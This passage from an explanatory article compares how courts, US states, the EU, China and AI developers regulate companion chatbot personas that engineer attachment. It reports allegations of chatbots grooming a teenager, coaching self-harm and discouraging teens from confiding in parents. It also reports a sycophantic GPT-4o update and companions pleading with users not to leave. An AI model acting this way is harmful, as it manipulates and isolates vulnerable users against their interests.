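A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of the conversations in which attachment might form, because most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose assistants, according to the UK survey. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots.

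### What courts have decided

Lawsuits could reach personas that these laws exempt. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, but courts have decided very little so far. The best-known ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. He had been in a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that his parents allege exploited and sexually groomed him.

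On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, dismissed Garcia's claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the others proceed, including claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output is speech.

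At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Judge Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. The family settled in January 2026, before trial, so no court will decide those questions in this case. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

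Her distinction between an app's design and its expression is hard to apply to a persona. Failing to check users' ages is clearly design. A character's declaration of love is expression, but a company's decision to have every character declare its love when a user returns after a day away looks like design. The more systematically a deployer engineers attachment, the easier it is to describe the persona as a product feature.

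Negligence fits foreseeable side effects better. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* summarises the theory as a claim that the harm was foreseeable and that the company released its chatbot without adequate safety evaluations and guardrails. Published audits and experiments strengthen such a claim each year, because a company can no longer say the risks were unknown.

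States have also begun to sue. Kentucky was the first to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. It also alleges that ChatGPT does this while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate and preying on the vulnerable. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

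OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. It also said that it reminds people to take breaks. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

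No court has ruled on the states' allegations. OpenAI's figures are evidence against the suggestion that most teenagers are hooked, but an average of 15 minutes could still include a small number who talk for hours. If a court accepted that simulated compassion can deceive consumers, the ruling would affect far more than products used by minors, because consumer protection laws also cover adults and make no exception for personas used by hotels or clinics.

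### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

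Under the words "objective or effect", regulators need not prove what the company intended, so a company cannot defend itself just by pleading that nobody wrote the behavior. The act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, confirm this, but they exempt distortions caused by outside factors the company could not reasonably have foreseen or mitigated. European law is thus closer than Connecticut's to a test of foreseeable harm.

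The threshold of significant harm excludes most of what companion apps do. Someone who pays for one more month because a companion begged has lost perhaps $20 and been upset for an evening. Under the recitals, harm can accumulate over time, which could cover a user who gradually gives up her friends, but a regulator would have to show that the persona caused this. The recitals also protect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, so a medication coach run by a health service would probably be safe. The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as the army's robot.

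Since August 2026 the act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a companion app.

China regulates the purpose of a persona most directly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on AI services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology, or inducing addiction and dependence. It also required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and barred companionship services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. The final interim measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, forbid services from inducing emotional dependence or offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

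Unlike the American laws, these rules protect adults from engineered dependence, and they do not require significant harm. But they also serve the state's interest in controlling what people read and say. The draft banned both emotional manipulation and content that endangers national security, and a regulator with such wide discretion can use a rule against dependence for other purposes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow deployers to do

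A deployer that rents a model from a developer must also follow the developer's rules. These rules can apply to personas that no legislation covers, since the same model may power a companion app, a hotel concierge and a medication coach.

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how its models should think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, whom we return to because they add value and not out of compulsion. Claude should not flatter people or try to get them to use it or rely on it more. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while helping them find other sources.

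Deployers, which the constitution calls operators, may give Claude a different name and personality and restrict what it discusses, but they may not turn it against the people it is talking to. Whatever its instructions, Claude should not deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human, or manipulate them against their interests through false urgency, threats or the exploitation of their emotions. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

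In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and neither deployers nor users can override it. The Model Spec also forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. That restriction does not extend to a deployer's revenue, because a deployer may legitimately instruct the assistant to promote its products, as a shop does in OpenAI's example.

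The documents differ most over a persona that manipulates people for their own good. Suppose the health service tells its coach to sound hurt when a patient misses a pill. Anthropic's constitution allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, so Claude should refuse to pretend to be hurt, even though the patient wants to recover. OpenAI's section on real-world ties would not clearly apply, since a patient can feel guilty about a pill without becoming isolated or dependent. The objection would have to come from OpenAI's general rules on honesty.

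Law and company rules both leave considerable room for personas to express affection. Under Anthropic's constitution, honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, and lines spoken in a role-play the user set up are not lies. A companion's "I missed you" might count as role-play if the user treats the relationship as a story, but it is harder to defend if the user believes it.

The obvious weakness of these rules is that the companies that wrote them also judge whether they are following them. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Joshi and colleagues found that ChatGPT has also ended answers with teasers that invite another message. A deployer that dislikes the rules can build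 its persona on a freely downloadable model and run it on its own servers, where no developer monitors how it is used.

### One plea under each set of rules

Suppose a 40-year-old subscriber tries to cancel, and her AI companion replies, "Please don't leave me." The table shows what each set of rules covers and whether it would prevent that reply.

| Rules | What they look at | Would they prevent the plea? |
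|---|---|---|
| California | Mainly notice and crises | No |
| Oregon, Washington and Hawaii | Mainly what the chatbot does | No, because she is an adult |
| Connecticut | What the chatbot does and the purpose behind it | No, because she is an adult |
| US consumer protection and product liability law | Deception, defects and foreseeable harm | Unsettled |
| EU AI Act | Objective or effect, with significant harm | Only if significant harm is likely |
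| China's interim measures | Dependence and how the service is designed | Probably |
| Anthropic's constitution | The means of influence and the user's interests | Yes, if the model complies |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Isolation and emotional reliance | Probably, if the model complies |

California's law mostly governs what users are told, and the company could comply without changing the plea. The rules in Connecticut, the EU and China address the deployer's purpose, at least in part, as do the two AI companies' limits on what deployers may instruct the AI to do. Oregon and Washington mostly regulate the persona's behaviour. This is a rough substitute for regulating purpose, because a companion rarely has a good reason to make a child feel guilty about going to bed.

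In principle, it is better for laws to target a company's purpose than its companions' behaviour, since the same warm sentence can help a patient or pressure a subscriber into staying. But purpose is harder to prove. Rules about behaviour are easier to enforce but also easier to evade, as Oregon's treatment of teasers shows. A legislature could combine the two approaches by banning a few specific acts, such as having a companion plead with users who try to cancel, and requiring companies to keep records of the metrics they use to choose between personas. None of the five state laws compared here requires such records. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referral notices they issued, but not how often their companions asked users to stay.
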